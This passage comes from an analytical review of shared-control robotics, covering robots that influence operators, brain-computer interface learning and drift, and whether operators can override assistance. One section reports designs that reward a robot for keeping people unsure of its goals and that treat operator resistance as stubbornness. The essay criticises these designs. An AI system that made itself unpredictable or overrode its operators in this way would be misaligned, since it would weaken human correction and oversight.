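Sagheb and colleagues then tried to preserve the influence by making robots harder to predict. They considered adding random noise to the robot's actions, rewarding it for taking unfamiliar paths, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its objectives. The third method uses this reward:

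total reward = task reward + λ × H(b)

Here b is the person's presumed belief about the robot's objectives, such as how much weight it gives to avoiding a collision. H(b) is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much the person's uncertainty adds to the robot's reward. A car using this method therefore gains reward if the driver can't tell whether it will get out of her way. In simulations with five kinds of artificial driver, the method slowed every kind more than the original program or added noise did.

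The researchers tested this method on 11 people who repeatedly crossed a room to collect blocks while a drone flew across their path. The predictable drone backed away whenever a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away.

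That result is weaker than it looks. The time a drone spends backing away depends on its own rule as well as on people's behaviour, so a drone that waits until someone is very close will back away less even if everyone walks as before. The statistical test also treated crossings as independent, although they came from only 11 people. And the study did not establish that the predictable drone lost influence. The drone backed away somewhat more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09, which matches the reported t statistic only if the test was one-tailed).

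*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), a later driving study, provides better evidence. It adds a second level to the model of the driver. The first level is her current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the second is the rule by which she changes strategy, such as slowing down if the autonomous car merges. Earlier programs estimated the strategy but treated the rule as fixed. The new program also estimates how its own actions change the rule. After several merges, a driver may start accelerating to block the car, so the program may do better by keeping the car in its lane.

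Twenty people each drove 180 trials, 60 each with the original program, the original with noise, and the new program. All three influenced people at first, but only the new program still did so after 30 trials in each setting. Drivers made less progress against it on the highway and at the intersection. It also caused fewer collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it caused about as many as the noisy program.

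Participants rated the new program as harder to predict than either of the others, and felt they had to change their driving more. Noise alone did not preserve the influence, so unpredictability was not enough. The new program differed in how it modelled drivers' adaptation, which may partly explain why it was harder to predict. "Long-term" in these studies means tens of encounters, so they do not show whether the influence would last for months.

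These findings may apply only partly to shared control. A driver can steer around another car, but an operator can resist a robot arm only through the program that controls it. She could still learn to exploit that program. In the bottle example, refusing twice lowers the average estimate of her adaptability from 0.5 to 0.17, so an operator who discovered this could push firmly at the start of every task. The program would then rate her as less adaptable because of resistance that its own behaviour had prompted. The three people who returned to their first bottle may have been starting to resist in this way, but three people in three trials are too few to tell.

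### Predictability and influence

Whether a robot gains influence by being unpredictable depends on what it is meant to make people do. The autonomous car needed drivers to give way when passing would have earned them more points, so drivers benefited from anticipating the car's actions. The arm in the bottle task needed the operator to adopt its goal, so she had to be able to tell what that goal was. This is why a clear movement has twice the effect of an ambiguous one in the adaptability model.

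Spoken commands can help a robot steer the operator's choices. Nikolaidis let the table-carrying robot give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." Every participant who worked with this version switched to the robot's preferred direction, compared with 60 per cent when it could only move the table. Trust was similar in the two groups. The robot was less effective when it only claimed to know the best way to do the task, because participants did not believe it.

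Some recent designs for shared control try to make it easier for the operator to tell what the robot is doing. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm chooses movements that bring it closer to the inferred goal and distinguish that goal from the others. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, the most efficient path to the tissue may leave the operator unsure which one the robot has selected. A path that clearly leads to the tissue lets her correct the robot if it is wrong, or ease off if it is right. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports that assistance which communicated the robot's guidance reduced disagreement between operator and robot. Ordinary assistance did not noticeably reduce it, and in one scenario it produced more disagreement than no assistance.

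When the arm's movements are legible, the operator can predict what it will do and learn to work around it. A designer who wants the robot to influence her choices may therefore be tempted to make it less predictable. In shared control, this would also disrupt the internal model she uses to steer, so she would have more trouble correcting the arm's mistakes as well as resisting its influence.

### When the robot's goal is wrong

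The argument for steering is strongest when the robot has relevant information that the operator lacks. A robot helping to carry a table may hit the door frame if it cannot see the door, and the person at the other end may not know what its cameras can see. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a short paper with the same title as Nikolaidis's thesis, therefore describes the robot as an equal partner that should maximize its own reward function instead of the person's. A robot that follows an operator's bad choice can also leave the operator worse off, as when an unstable grasp makes the task fail.

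However, this reasoning assumes that the robot's reward function ranks the goals correctly. In the bottle model, the values of 11 and 10 are fixed. If the designers had them the wrong way round, the program would steer people towards the worse bottle just as effectively. The operator's resistance would not correct the mistake, because the program treats it only as evidence that she is stubborn. She may know that the bottle the robot is steering her towards is empty, or she may want the other one, in which case it makes little sense to call her choice suboptimal.

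Even a fairly accurate robot should often defer to the operator. Suppose one of two bottles is better, the operator picks it 90 per cent of the time, the robot picks it 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when the robot is right and the operator wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or when the operator is right and the robot wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), so the robot is right in only 31 per cent of disagreements. If the robot's accuracy were 95 per cent, it would be right in 68 per cent of them, and steering would help more often than harm. Whether steering is justified therefore depends on how accurate the robot is compared with the particular operator, which the bottle experiment did not measure.

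A program could allow for this by treating the values of the goals as uncertain and raising its estimate for the operator's choice when she insists on it. It would then yield to her partly because she might be right, and would have less reason to override her objections in the last few steps. It would still be difficult to tell whether she was insisting out of knowledge or habit.

Operators notice when a robot works against them. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people compared several assistance methods with direct teleoperation. They complained that one existing method "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eleven preferred the study's new method, which they rated as better at inferring their goals, and the twelfth preferred no assistance.

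## What changes over weeks and months

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, but people who depend on a wheelchair or a prosthesis use it for years. Over that time, the signals between operator and machine also drift, as electrodes shift and the brain activity behind the same imagined movement changes. In *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm* (2016), people steered a robot arm over two to four months using EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They kept good control, but it could vary from day to day. The researchers attributed this to several causes, including mental state, electrode position and time of day.

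If performance improves over several months, the operator or the machine may have learned, or the signals may have drifted in a helpful direction, though drift can also hide learning.

### Learning and drift in the same signal

Take the simplified armband decoder from earlier, with "left" centred on −1, "right" on +1 and the boundary at 0. Suppose repeated gestures vary around each centre with a standard deviation of 1. A common measure of how distinct the two gestures are divides the distance between their centres by their combined spread:

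separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. At the start, the separation is 2 / √2, or 1.41. Over the next six months, the operator learns to make her gestures more consistently, which halves both standard deviations, while drift moves both centres up by 0.8. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| | Separation | Accuracy with the original decoder |
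|---|---|---|
| First day | 1.41 | 84% |
| Drift only | 1.41 | 77% |
| Learning only | 2.83 | 98% |
| Drift and learning | 2.83 | 83% |

With both changes, her gestures are twice as distinct as on the first day, but the original decoder is slightly less accurate. Moving its boundary to the new midpoint, 0.8, would raise accuracy to 98 per cent. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would credit the recalibration with the whole improvement, but without her learning, recalibration could have restored accuracy only to 84 per cent.

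### The Cybathlon pilots

In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) followed two men with tetraplegia as they trained for the 2016 brain-computer interface race at the Cybathlon, an international competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. The men steered an avatar in a video game, not a robot. The game did not infer their goals or help them steer, so the study concerns mutual adaptation between a person and a decoder, without shared control.

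The track had 16 coloured segments in random order. On three kinds of segment, the pilot had to send the right command (spin, jump or slide) to speed the avatar up, and on the fourth he had to send nothing. A wrong command slowed the avatar for up to four seconds. A perfect race took 54 seconds, and a pilot who never sent a command would finish in 162.

The decoder distinguished imagined movement of both hands from imagined movement of both feet. Sixteen times a second, it calculated the probability of each and added this to the evidence so far. When the evidence for one movement passed a threshold, the decoder sent a command. Hands meant "spin", feet meant "jump", and one followed quickly by the other meant "slide". To send nothing, the pilot avoided imagining either movement, which usually kept the evidence below the threshold.

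The first pilot, aged 48, had taken part in brain-control studies years before. He trained for 35 sessions between April and October and ran 182 races. The second, aged 30, had no such experience. He trained for 16 sessions from July and ran 57 races. The researchers fitted candidate decoders to the new data after every session, but discarded most because they performed no better, and recalibrated each pilot's decoder only twice. The table compares the first four racing sessions with the last four, which include the competition.

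| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Race time | 139 s → 117 s | 146 s → 118 s |
| Command accuracy | 53.8% → 93.8% | 81.9% → 96.8% |
| Segments crossed without a false command | 19.2% → 29.1% | 34.3% → 31.0% |

Command accuracy is the share of segments on which the pilot sent the correct command in time. A wrong command on the same segment does not lower it, so a pilot could be over 90 per cent accurate and still send many false commands. The last row may cover only the segments where the pilot had to send nothing, because the researchers mostly use "false positive" for commands sent there. Either way, the pilots became much better at sending the right command, but not much better at sending none. In a wheelchair, false commands could cause turns the driver did not intend.

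Some of the first pilot's improvement came from changes to the controls. He began with three imagined movements, which worked badly, and the team then redesigned the scheme with his help. At one stage he alternated between two versions that differed in how he triggered "slide". His last ten races with the older version averaged 130 seconds, and his first ten with the newer one averaged 112. That 18-second difference is large compared with his overall improvement of 23 seconds.

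The evidence that the pilots themselves learned is better. The separation between their brain patterns for hands and feet rose gradually and kept rising after the last recalibration, when the decoder was no longer changing. Higher separation correlated with higher command accuracy in both men (0.56 and 0.37). Some of the second pilot's late recordings contained an unexplained high-frequency signal, but the trend remained after the researchers filtered it out.

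Perdikis and colleagues recommend infrequent recalibration, because a person may struggle to learn a decoder that keeps changing. This is plausible, but the study was uncontrolled, and neither pilot trained with frequent recalibration. The researchers propose the competing teams as a control group, since the six that answered a questionnaire had concentrated on machine learning. But those teams also had different pilots and amounts of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recalibration.

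Months of training did not make control dependable. In the qualifying round, the first pilot finished in 90 seconds, the fastest time of the competition. In the final a few hours later, he came fourth in 190 seconds, slower than if he had sent no commands at all. The brain pattern for imagined hand movements had disappeared at the location the decoder relied on, so he could not spin or slide. Stress may have contributed, as about 4,600 people were watching. The second pilot won the final in 125 seconds.

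### A year without practice

A later Cybathlon pilot took a year off between competitions, which gave a rare test of how long such skills last. Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, studied this man, who had severe weakness in his arms and legs from an inherited nerve disease. He steered a vehicle in a game with the same two imagined movements and won in both 2019 and 2020. His eight months of training were split by the break.

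The researchers recalibrated his decoder four times by early July 2019 and then left it alone until late October 2020. His average race times were:

| Races | Average time |
|---|---|
| First 15 in 2019 | 243 s |
| Last 15 in 2019 | 210 s |
| Last 15 in 2020 | 174 s |

His first 15 races after the break did not differ significantly from his last 15 before it. He resumed with the old decoder, so recalibration cannot explain why he was still as fast. He had kept the skill, and drift had not made the decoder useless. The later improvement is harder to attribute because the researchers updated the decoder again shortly before the 2020 competition. His times improved on all three kinds of section that needed a command but not on those that needed none, which the 2016 pilots had also found hard.

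Tortora and colleagues also measured how far his brain patterns had moved from those of the first day. One measure, based on signal strength at each electrode, rose during the 2019 training and fell back close to its starting level over the break. The other, based on how signals at different electrodes varied together, stayed high after the break in the frequency band that the decoder used, as did his driving skill. The researchers suggest using this second measure to track learning and decide when to recalibrate. The result fits earlier work in monkeys. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) found that the brain activity used to control a prosthetic device becomes stable and easy to recall with practice. But with one pilot and several measures to choose from, the match between the second measure and his driving could be a coincidence.

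### A wheelchair with shared control

In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) combined this kind of training with a robot that helps steer. Three people learned to turn a powered wheelchair left or right by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. They trained for five, three and two months. During training, they watched a steering wheel on a screen, and the chair turned on the spot after each correct command. Several days after training ended, they drove through a cluttered clinical room with four waypoints. The chair moved forward by default, and a program helped steer it using a camera and a laser rangefinder.

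The study covers months of learning to use a decoder, but the assistance was on only during a short test of shared control at the end, so the study provides no evidence about how people adapt to the assistance over months.

The first participant's accuracy rose from 38 per cent in the first ten runs to 87 per cent in the last ten. The second participant's accuracy stayed at about 68 per cent, and the separation between that person's brain patterns did not increase.

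The third participant's case shows how recalibration can interfere with learning. This person reached 98 per cent accuracy in the seventh session, using a new decoder fitted to the previous day's data. A week later, accuracy fell sharply, and by the tenth and last session it had recovered only to 74 per cent. The new decoder used an additional frequency band, in which training had made the two patterns more distinct. Tonin and colleagues think that drift then changed how the feedback responded, so the participant had to learn control again. The patterns were well separated in the last sessions, which supports this explanation, but the researchers could have tested it directly by going back to the old decoder for a session.

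They recalibrated the three decoders six, four and three times. The first participant's accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points in sessions with a new decoder and fell by 2 in the others. The third participant's rose by 9 points with a new decoder and by 0.5 in the other sessions. These averages probably overstate the benefit of recalibrating, because one reason for doing it was a persistent drop in performance, and performance often recovers after a bad spell without intervention. The changes also varied widely from session to session, with standard deviations of 15 to 21 points.

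The researchers judged it too costly to repeat the drives with the assistance switched off, so they estimated its effect by simulating drivers who matched each participant's accuracy and speed in sending commands. The table shows the average share of waypoints reached.

| Participant | Real drives, assistance on | Simulation, assistance on | Simulation, assistance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 98% | 83% |
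| Second | 45% | 53% | 23% |
| Third | 73% | 68% | 33% |

The simulated results with assistance are close to the real ones, which makes the simulated results without assistance more credible. But the simulated drivers could not adapt. A real person who noticed that the chair no longer helped might send more commands or time them differently.

The second participant sent no command for 83 per cent of the driving time, compared with 47 and 42 per cent for the other two. Tonin and colleagues treat this as time when the robot had full control. It is an imperfect measure of dependence, because sending no command is also the correct way to drive straight ahead. But the second participant's low accuracy and missed waypoints suggest that much of the time without commands was not deliberate.

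### Seven months with a fixed decoder

Researchers can deal with drift by building a decoder that tolerates it. At the University of California, San Francisco, a man paralysed by a stroke controlled a robot arm for over seven months through electrodes on the surface of his brain. UCSF (2025) announced that he could grasp, move and drop objects, and that earlier devices had worked for only a day or two without adjustment. The claim about earlier devices is too strong if it includes simpler systems, because the Cybathlon pilot's two-movement decoder still worked after a year.

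The announcement also credits an AI model that can adjust to small changes in the brain as a person learns, but a preprint of the work, *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* (Natraj, Seko and colleagues, 2023), describes the decoder as fixed over the seven months. The researchers had allowed for drift when they designed it. The title of the published version, *Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days* (Natraj, Seko and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they did so by sampling the man's brain signals on different days. In the stricter sense, the machine was not adaptive during those months, and only the operator could learn.

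Before the arm experiments, Natraj and colleagues ran a daily procedure that helps separate drift from learning. The man first imagined a set of movements without feedback, and the researchers fitted a decoder to the signals. He then repeated the movements while an arrow on a screen showed the direction the decoder had chosen. Finally, the researchers updated the decoder with the new data, and he did the task again.

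| Daily step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 68% |
| Feedback from the first decoder | 80% |
| Feedback from the updated decoder | 86% |

The signals without feedback act as a reference for drift. From day to day, the centres of the brain patterns shifted together but stayed about the same distance apart, as in the drift-only row of the armband example. With feedback, the patterns became more distinct, mostly because they varied less, and this effect grew with practice over the days. The patterns without feedback did not become significantly more distinct, so what he learned was specific to using the interface. The updated decoder always came second, so the last improvement, from 80 to 86 per cent, combines the benefits of the new decoder and extra practice.

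Another approach is to realign the signals and keep the old decoder. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, recorded two people imagining reaches in different directions over 1,106 and 871 days. For each pair of days, they reduced each day's recordings to a few underlying patterns and aligned the two sets. In the armband example, the equivalent would be subtracting 0.8 from every reading. Alignment can correct for drift without relearning what each pattern means, so the machine is less likely to absorb the operator's errors.

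Lee, Cubillos and colleagues (2026) also tested fixed decoders with muscle signals in *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration*. A person with an amputated forearm and an able-bodied monkey controlled virtual fingers through implanted electrodes. The researchers tracked performance for several months without changing the decoder's parameters, so any trend must come from the operator or the signals.

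### Four weeks with a collision-avoidance system

Longer studies with more participants tend to use simpler machines. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) at the University of Tsukuba had 42 people drive in a simulator once a week for four weeks. Drivers had to overtake slower cars, sometimes with another vehicle dangerously close in the next lane.

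The system adapts only in the looser sense that its help varies with the situation. A fixed table assigns a degree of hazard to each position of the other vehicle. At the three lower degrees, the system sounds a warning and stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can overcome the resistance by pushing harder. If the other vehicle is in the blind spot, the system disconnects the steering wheel and steers the car itself. The paper doesn't describe the system learning from the driver, so all the adaptation came from the driver.

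Each driver faced four dangerous overtakes per week, or 168 for the whole group. The researchers counted a crash whenever the two vehicles came within one second of colliding.

| Week | Assistance and instruction | Crashes out of 168 | Time before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No assistance | 77 | 1.63 s |
| 2 | Assistance, with a two-page manual | 26 | 1.01 s |
| 3 | Assistance, after 30 minutes of training with slides | 8 | 0.79 s |
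| 4 | Assistance, after 30 minutes of practical training | 0 | 0.67 s |

The drivers had trouble with the system at first. In the second week, they turned the wheel almost twice as far during dangerous overtakes as they had without assistance (0.18 radians against 0.10). Sixteen of the 26 crashes that week happened when a fast car was approaching from behind, a case in which drivers could still overpower the stiffened wheel. Muslim and Itoh suggest that drivers had no suitable internal model of the system when they first used it. By the fourth week, the steering angle during dangerous overtakes had fallen to 0.04 radians.

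The cause of the later improvement is unclear. Everyone went through the weeks in the same order, so training, practice with the system and familiarity with the hazards all increased together. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that the design cannot separate training from exposure. The study also had no group that drove for four weeks without assistance, so some of the drop in crashes after the first week could have come from practice alone. A fifth-week test with the assistance off would have helped to show how much the drivers themselves had improved.

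Sixteen dangerous overtakes in a month is also too little experience to show much about what happens over months of uneventful driving, when attention may decline.

### Attributing long-term change

The studies differ in what they held constant, which limits what each can explain:

| Study | People and duration | Changes to the machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdikis and colleagues | 2 pilots, about 6 and 3 months | Two recalibrations each | Other teams, through a questionnaire |
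| Tortora and colleagues | 1 pilot, 8 months of training around a year's break | Four recalibrations in 2019, one in 2020 | Same decoder before and after the break |
| Tonin and colleagues | 3 wheelchair users, 5, 3 and 2 months | Six, four and three recalibrations | Simulated drives without assistance |
| Natraj and colleagues | 1 arm user, over 7 months | None during the seven months | Earlier sessions with and without feedback |
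| Muslim and Itoh | 42 drivers, 4 weekly sessions | None | First session without assistance |

None of them followed people who operate robots at work, and none compared similar groups who trained with a changing machine and with a fixed one. Without such groups, researchers can still learn a good deal by testing old and new decoders on old and new signals. Suppose an operator's accuracy rises from 55 per cent in the first month to 90 per cent in the sixth, and that the other two combinations give these invented results:

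| | Signals from month 1 | Signals from month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder from month 1 | 55% | 70% |
| Decoder from month 6 | 60% | 90% |

The total gain is 35 points. The new signals add 15 points when used with the old decoder, and the new decoder adds 5 when used with the old signals. The remaining 15 points appear only when the new signals and new decoder are used together. Researchers cannot assign these points to either one because they come from the fit between the two. Successful mutual adaptation should produce a large remainder of this kind.

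Researchers can test the old decoder on new signals by loading it again for a session. To test the new decoder on old signals, they have to replay recordings, as Perdikis and colleagues did with their candidate decoders. The recordings contain only the operator's reactions to the old decoder, so a replay leaves out how she would have responded to the new one, for example by correcting the cursor when it went too far left.

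The new signals also reflect both drift and the operator's learning. A short block without feedback at the start of each session, as in the experiments of Natraj and colleagues, shows how far the centres of the patterns have moved. The separation measure shows whether the patterns have become more distinct. Rising separation is evidence of learning, though better electrode contact could also cause it.

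To measure the effect of recalibration, researchers could introduce a new decoder at a randomly chosen time instead of waiting for a bad session. Spontaneous recovery from a bad spell would then be equally likely with either decoder. This would work even with a single participant, but each decoder would need to stay in place for several sessions. In the wheelchair study, the third participant's accuracy was excellent on the new decoder's first day but collapsed a week later, so a first-day comparison would have counted the recalibration as a success.

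## Whether the operator can still override the machine

An operator may see the arm heading for the wrong cup and still fail to stop it. Her command may be too weak to override the machine's, her correction may come too late, or she may not know which input will produce the motion she wants.

### Authority

Suppose the machine is certain that the operator wants the left cup, so its command is −1, while she pushes fully right, at +1. The blend gives:

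applied command = w × (+1) + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1

When the operator pushes fully right and the robot commands full speed left, a blend weight of 0.8 on her command moves the arm right at 0.6 of full speed. At a weight of 0.5, the two commands cancel and the arm stands still. Below 0.5, the arm moves left however hard she pushes, so she cannot override the robot by pushing against it.

The operator's push also affects the arm's motion by changing the program's estimate of her goal. The table shows the arm's speed when she pushes right after pushing left twice.

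| Operator's blend weight | Machine certain of the left cup | First push right | Second push right | Third push right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.60 | +0.68 | +0.80 | +0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.28 | +0.20 | +0.68 |

At a weight of 0.2, the arm doesn't turn around until the operator's second push right, because by then the program favours neither cup. An operator with little direct authority can therefore still override the machine by changing its estimate of her goal. She can't do this if no goal on the program's list matches what she wants, as with the fridge in the earlier example.

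The blend weight may also change as the arm moves. If the machine's share equals Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence, and that confidence starts to rise 20 centimetres from the predicted goal, the operator's share falls below one half in the last 10 centimetres. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a navigation system, likewise gives little help far from goals and obstacles, and more when the robot is about to collide or reach the predicted goal. This is useful if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the operator has the least authority just before the robot reaches the wrong goal.

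When the machine acts through forces on the handle, the operator's ability to override it depends on physical strength. De Jonge (2012), in *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, describes guidance that pulls the operator's hand towards a stored path with a maximum force of 0.5 to 1.6 newtons, depending on the width of the passage, which an adult can easily overpower. In Muslim and Itoh's car, by contrast, the system disconnected the steering wheel in some situations, so no force from the driver would have had any effect.

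### Time

An operator with enough authority to override the program may still be unable to do so quickly, because the program still counts her earlier pushes to the left as evidence that she wants to go that way. On an unassisted arm, two pushes left and three right would leave the arm one step to the right of where it started. With an assistance weight of 0.5, the same pushes move the arm 1.74 steps left and then only 1.5 steps back, so it ends 0.24 steps to the left of where it started.

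The lag grows with the length of the mistake. After ten pushes left, the odds in favour of the left cup are about a million to one. At a weight of 0.5, each of the next seven pushes right moves the arm at less than 2 per cent of full speed, and the operator may think the joystick has failed. At a weight of 0.2, the arm keeps moving left during the first nine pushes right. If the program updates ten times a second, the odds take a second to return to even. For comparison, operators in the system of Genua and colleagues had roughly 1.8 seconds between a confident guess and the end of the movement.

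A designer could shorten the lag by capping the odds. With a cap of 16 to 1, two pushes right would always restore even odds, and the assistance could still reach 88 per cent of full strength. Aronson and Short cite an earlier method that adjusts the robot's behaviour to keep goal inference from trapping the operator in a single task.

The system in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* compares the robot's planned actions with the operator's last six commands and with the direction of the latest one. If it used only the latest command, it would infer a new goal faster but react to every twitch of the hand. If it used only the last six, it would respond slowly to a new goal. Twelve people tested the system, and in some trials a sound told them to change goals partway through. Ordinary assistance with the same goal inference shortened their tasks overall,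 but it increased disagreement only when they had to change goals and then change back. Because the sound prompted the change, the study measured how well people and robot recovered from it, not whether operators would notice on their own that the robot had the wrong goal, as they must in ordinary use.

An operator can override the robot sooner if she knows what goal it has inferred for her. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people visual or spoken feedback about the robot's inferred goal. With feedback, the inferred goal matched the person's actual goal better, and people intervened less often to correct the robot.

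### Learning to overcome the assistance

Aronson and Short tested whether people can learn to override assistance that works against them. They set up a robot arm in a university walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets, as in a claw machine. Participants steered the gripper horizontally with a joystick and pressed a button to lower it. They could keep steering as it descended, and it closed at a fixed height. Thirty people each made eight attempts, with no practice beforehand.

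The program used the standard algorithm but had the wrong goals. They were three points in a triangle around the table, and the cups stood inside the triangle, so the assistance pulled the gripper away from the cups whichever goal the program inferred.

In the first four attempts the blend weight was 0.5, and people grasped a cup in 42 of 120 trials. The researchers then changed the difficulty according to how well each person had done. The table's first-set results for each group are derived from the totals the researchers reported.

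| Second set | People | Blend weight | Robot speed | Successes in first set | Successes in second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 16 | 0.8 | Half | 9 of 64 | 61 of 64 |
| Unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | Same | 18 of 36 | 16 of 36 |
| Harder | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 times | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The five most skilled people succeeded in half their attempts with a weight of 0.2, even though directly opposing confident assistance cannot work at that weight. Several participants described finding a position above the cup where the arm would stay almost still, then starting the descent from there. Aronson and Short call these positions stable points of the combined motion. They arose from the interaction between the robot and the assistance, and the researchers had not designed them.

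The two-cup model shows how such a balance can arise if both of the program's goals are false and the cup the operator wants is between them, a little to the right of the gripper. The odds start even, and her blend weight is 0.2. A push right raises the program's odds for the right-hand goal, so the arm moves right by 0.68, mostly under the machine's power. A push left then restores even odds, so the assistance drops to zero and the arm moves back by only 0.2. The arm is now 0.48 to the right of where it started, and she can let go of the stick without it moving. The balance was probably harder to find in the real task, which had three false goals in two dimensions and a program that rescaled its assistance to a fixed strength.

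People also improved with practice. Thirteen of the 30 had one more success in the later halves of their two sets than in the earlier halves, 13 did equally well, and 4 had one fewer. The average gain of 0.3 successes was significant but small. The nine people whose difficulty stayed the same did no better in their second set, but the researchers had turned the triangle around, which may have cancelled some of what they had learned.

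The study shows that people can override conflicting assistance, but it provides little evidence of how much authority they need. Participants with a weight of 0.2 were in that group because they had done well, and the robot's speed changed along with the weight. The near-perfect results in the easier group could therefore come from the slower robot as much as from the higher weight. The study also had no group without assistance, so it is unclear how many of the 78 failures in the first set came from the assistance and how many from the difficulty of steering a claw. Some participants had also watched others before their turn.

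Successful grasps in the harder condition took 26 seconds on average, which was fast enough to win sweets but would be too slow to stop an arm about to knock over a cup of hot tea.

### Conflict for control

In a system with traded control, the operator gets full authority as soon as she switches to manual mode. But if the program can also switch modes, it may take control back while she is still operating the robot. Roboticists call such systems mixed-initiative and this problem conflict for control.

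In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) had 12 people use a real robot to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed toys that represented disaster victims. Each person did the search once with a joystick alone, once with the ability to switch between the joystick and autonomous driving, and once with a program that could also make the switch. The program compared the robot's progress toward the next waypoint with a planned path, and changed modes when the robot fell too far behind.

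Operators sometimes left the path deliberately, for example to get close enough to a sign to read it. The program classified this as poor driving and switched to autonomous mode, and the operators switched back to finish what they were doing. Runs averaged 15.1 switches with the program active, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. The program made 3.4 of the 15.1, so operators made nearly 12 themselves, more than they had made without the program, as one would expect if they were undoing its switches.

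Searches took 328 seconds on average when only the operator could switch, 350 when the program could too, and 366 with the joystick alone. Only the difference between 328 and 366 seconds was significant. Runs in which the program switched more often took longer. Either the conflict slowed people down, or the program may have intervened more often when people were struggling. Chiou and colleagues inferred the conflict from the switches and participants' comments, and did not count individual disputes.

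After every switch, the program could not switch again for a couple of seconds. This did not prevent the conflict, because manoeuvres often took longer than that. A longer wait would protect the operator's manoeuvre but would also delay help if she became distracted or lost her connection to the robot.

In an earlier simulated experiment by the same researchers, the program did better than operators who switched modes themselves. That task left less room for exploration, so people seldom did anything the program would misread. The design works when the operator is willing to hand over control and the program can do what she is trying to do. In the real offices, the program didn't detect that her goal had moved from the middle of the room to the sign.

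A program with a better estimate of what the operator is doing should therefore interfere less. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes one that uses information about the operator's state and intentions. In a simulated search with 13 people, the average number of conflicts fell from 9.92 with the earlier program to 4.77 with the new one, so about half remained. Collisions also fell, from 1.23 to 0.23, but that difference is not significant by the p value printed in the paper. Chiou and colleagues also suggest that the program and the operator could negotiate a switch, so that she could refuse one in the middle of a manoeuvre.

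### Taking over after long use

If the assistance fails or the operator switches it off, she has to control the device with the internal model she learned while assisted. In the two-cup example, she may have learned that reversing the stick after two pushes left moves the arm at 0.2. Without assistance, the same push moves it at 1, five times as fast, and she will probably overshoot. If the machine has also been learning, she may never have acquired part of the skill, and the operator in the gripper example would stop 8 centimetres short of every cup.

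There is little evidence on how well people take over from a robot after months of assisted use. Neither the wheelchair study by Tonin and colleagues nor the driving study by Muslim and Itoh ended by testing people with the assistance off. The retention that Fitzsimons and colleagues found after a week is more encouraging, but their robot made people produce every movement themselves, which many assistance programs do not.

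An operator's readiness to take over depends on attention as well as skill. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared a mode in which the robot decided when to change its level of autonomy with one in which the operator decided. People worked more efficiently and with less effort when the robot decided, but they were less aware of the situation around the robot. They would probably have needed longer to take over in an emergency, although situational awareness is not a direct measure of that. If the effect is general, a robot that becomes better at switching could leave the operator less prepared for when it switches wrongly.

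### What a learning machine does with an override

A machine that learns from its operator also learns from overrides. An operator who pushes to the right after several pushes to the left may have slipped, changed her mind about the cup, or objected to something the machine has been doing wrong for weeks. The designer has to decide how the program will interpret the push.

| Interpretation | What the program changes | What happens if it is wrong |
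|---|---|---|
| Noise | Little or nothing | The operator has to repeat or exaggerate her correction |
| A new goal | Its goal estimate for the current task | A slip sends the arm to the wrong cup, or the machine repeats an old mistake next time |
| A lesson | Its stored parameters | A single detour becomes a habit |

De Jonge's haptic guidance distinguishes noise from lessons by size and repetition. Twelve people used a handle to guide a dot around a loop with sharp corners, 20 times in a row. They imagined that the dot was a nuclear fuel rod and that the walls would damage it. The guidance pulled the handle towards a path, and the program moved points on that path according to this rule:

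new point = 0.2 × where the operator went + 0.8 × old point

The program applied the rule only where she had strayed at least 2.5 millimetres from the path, roughly the amount that laps normally varied from one to the next in a pilot test. If she cut a corner by 10 millimetres on one lap, the path would move 2 millimetres towards her, and if she did the same on the next lap, it would move another 1.6. The program also waited until the end of each run before using the new path, so that the guidance would not seem to shift under her hand, and it never moved the path closer than 2.5 millimetres to a wall.

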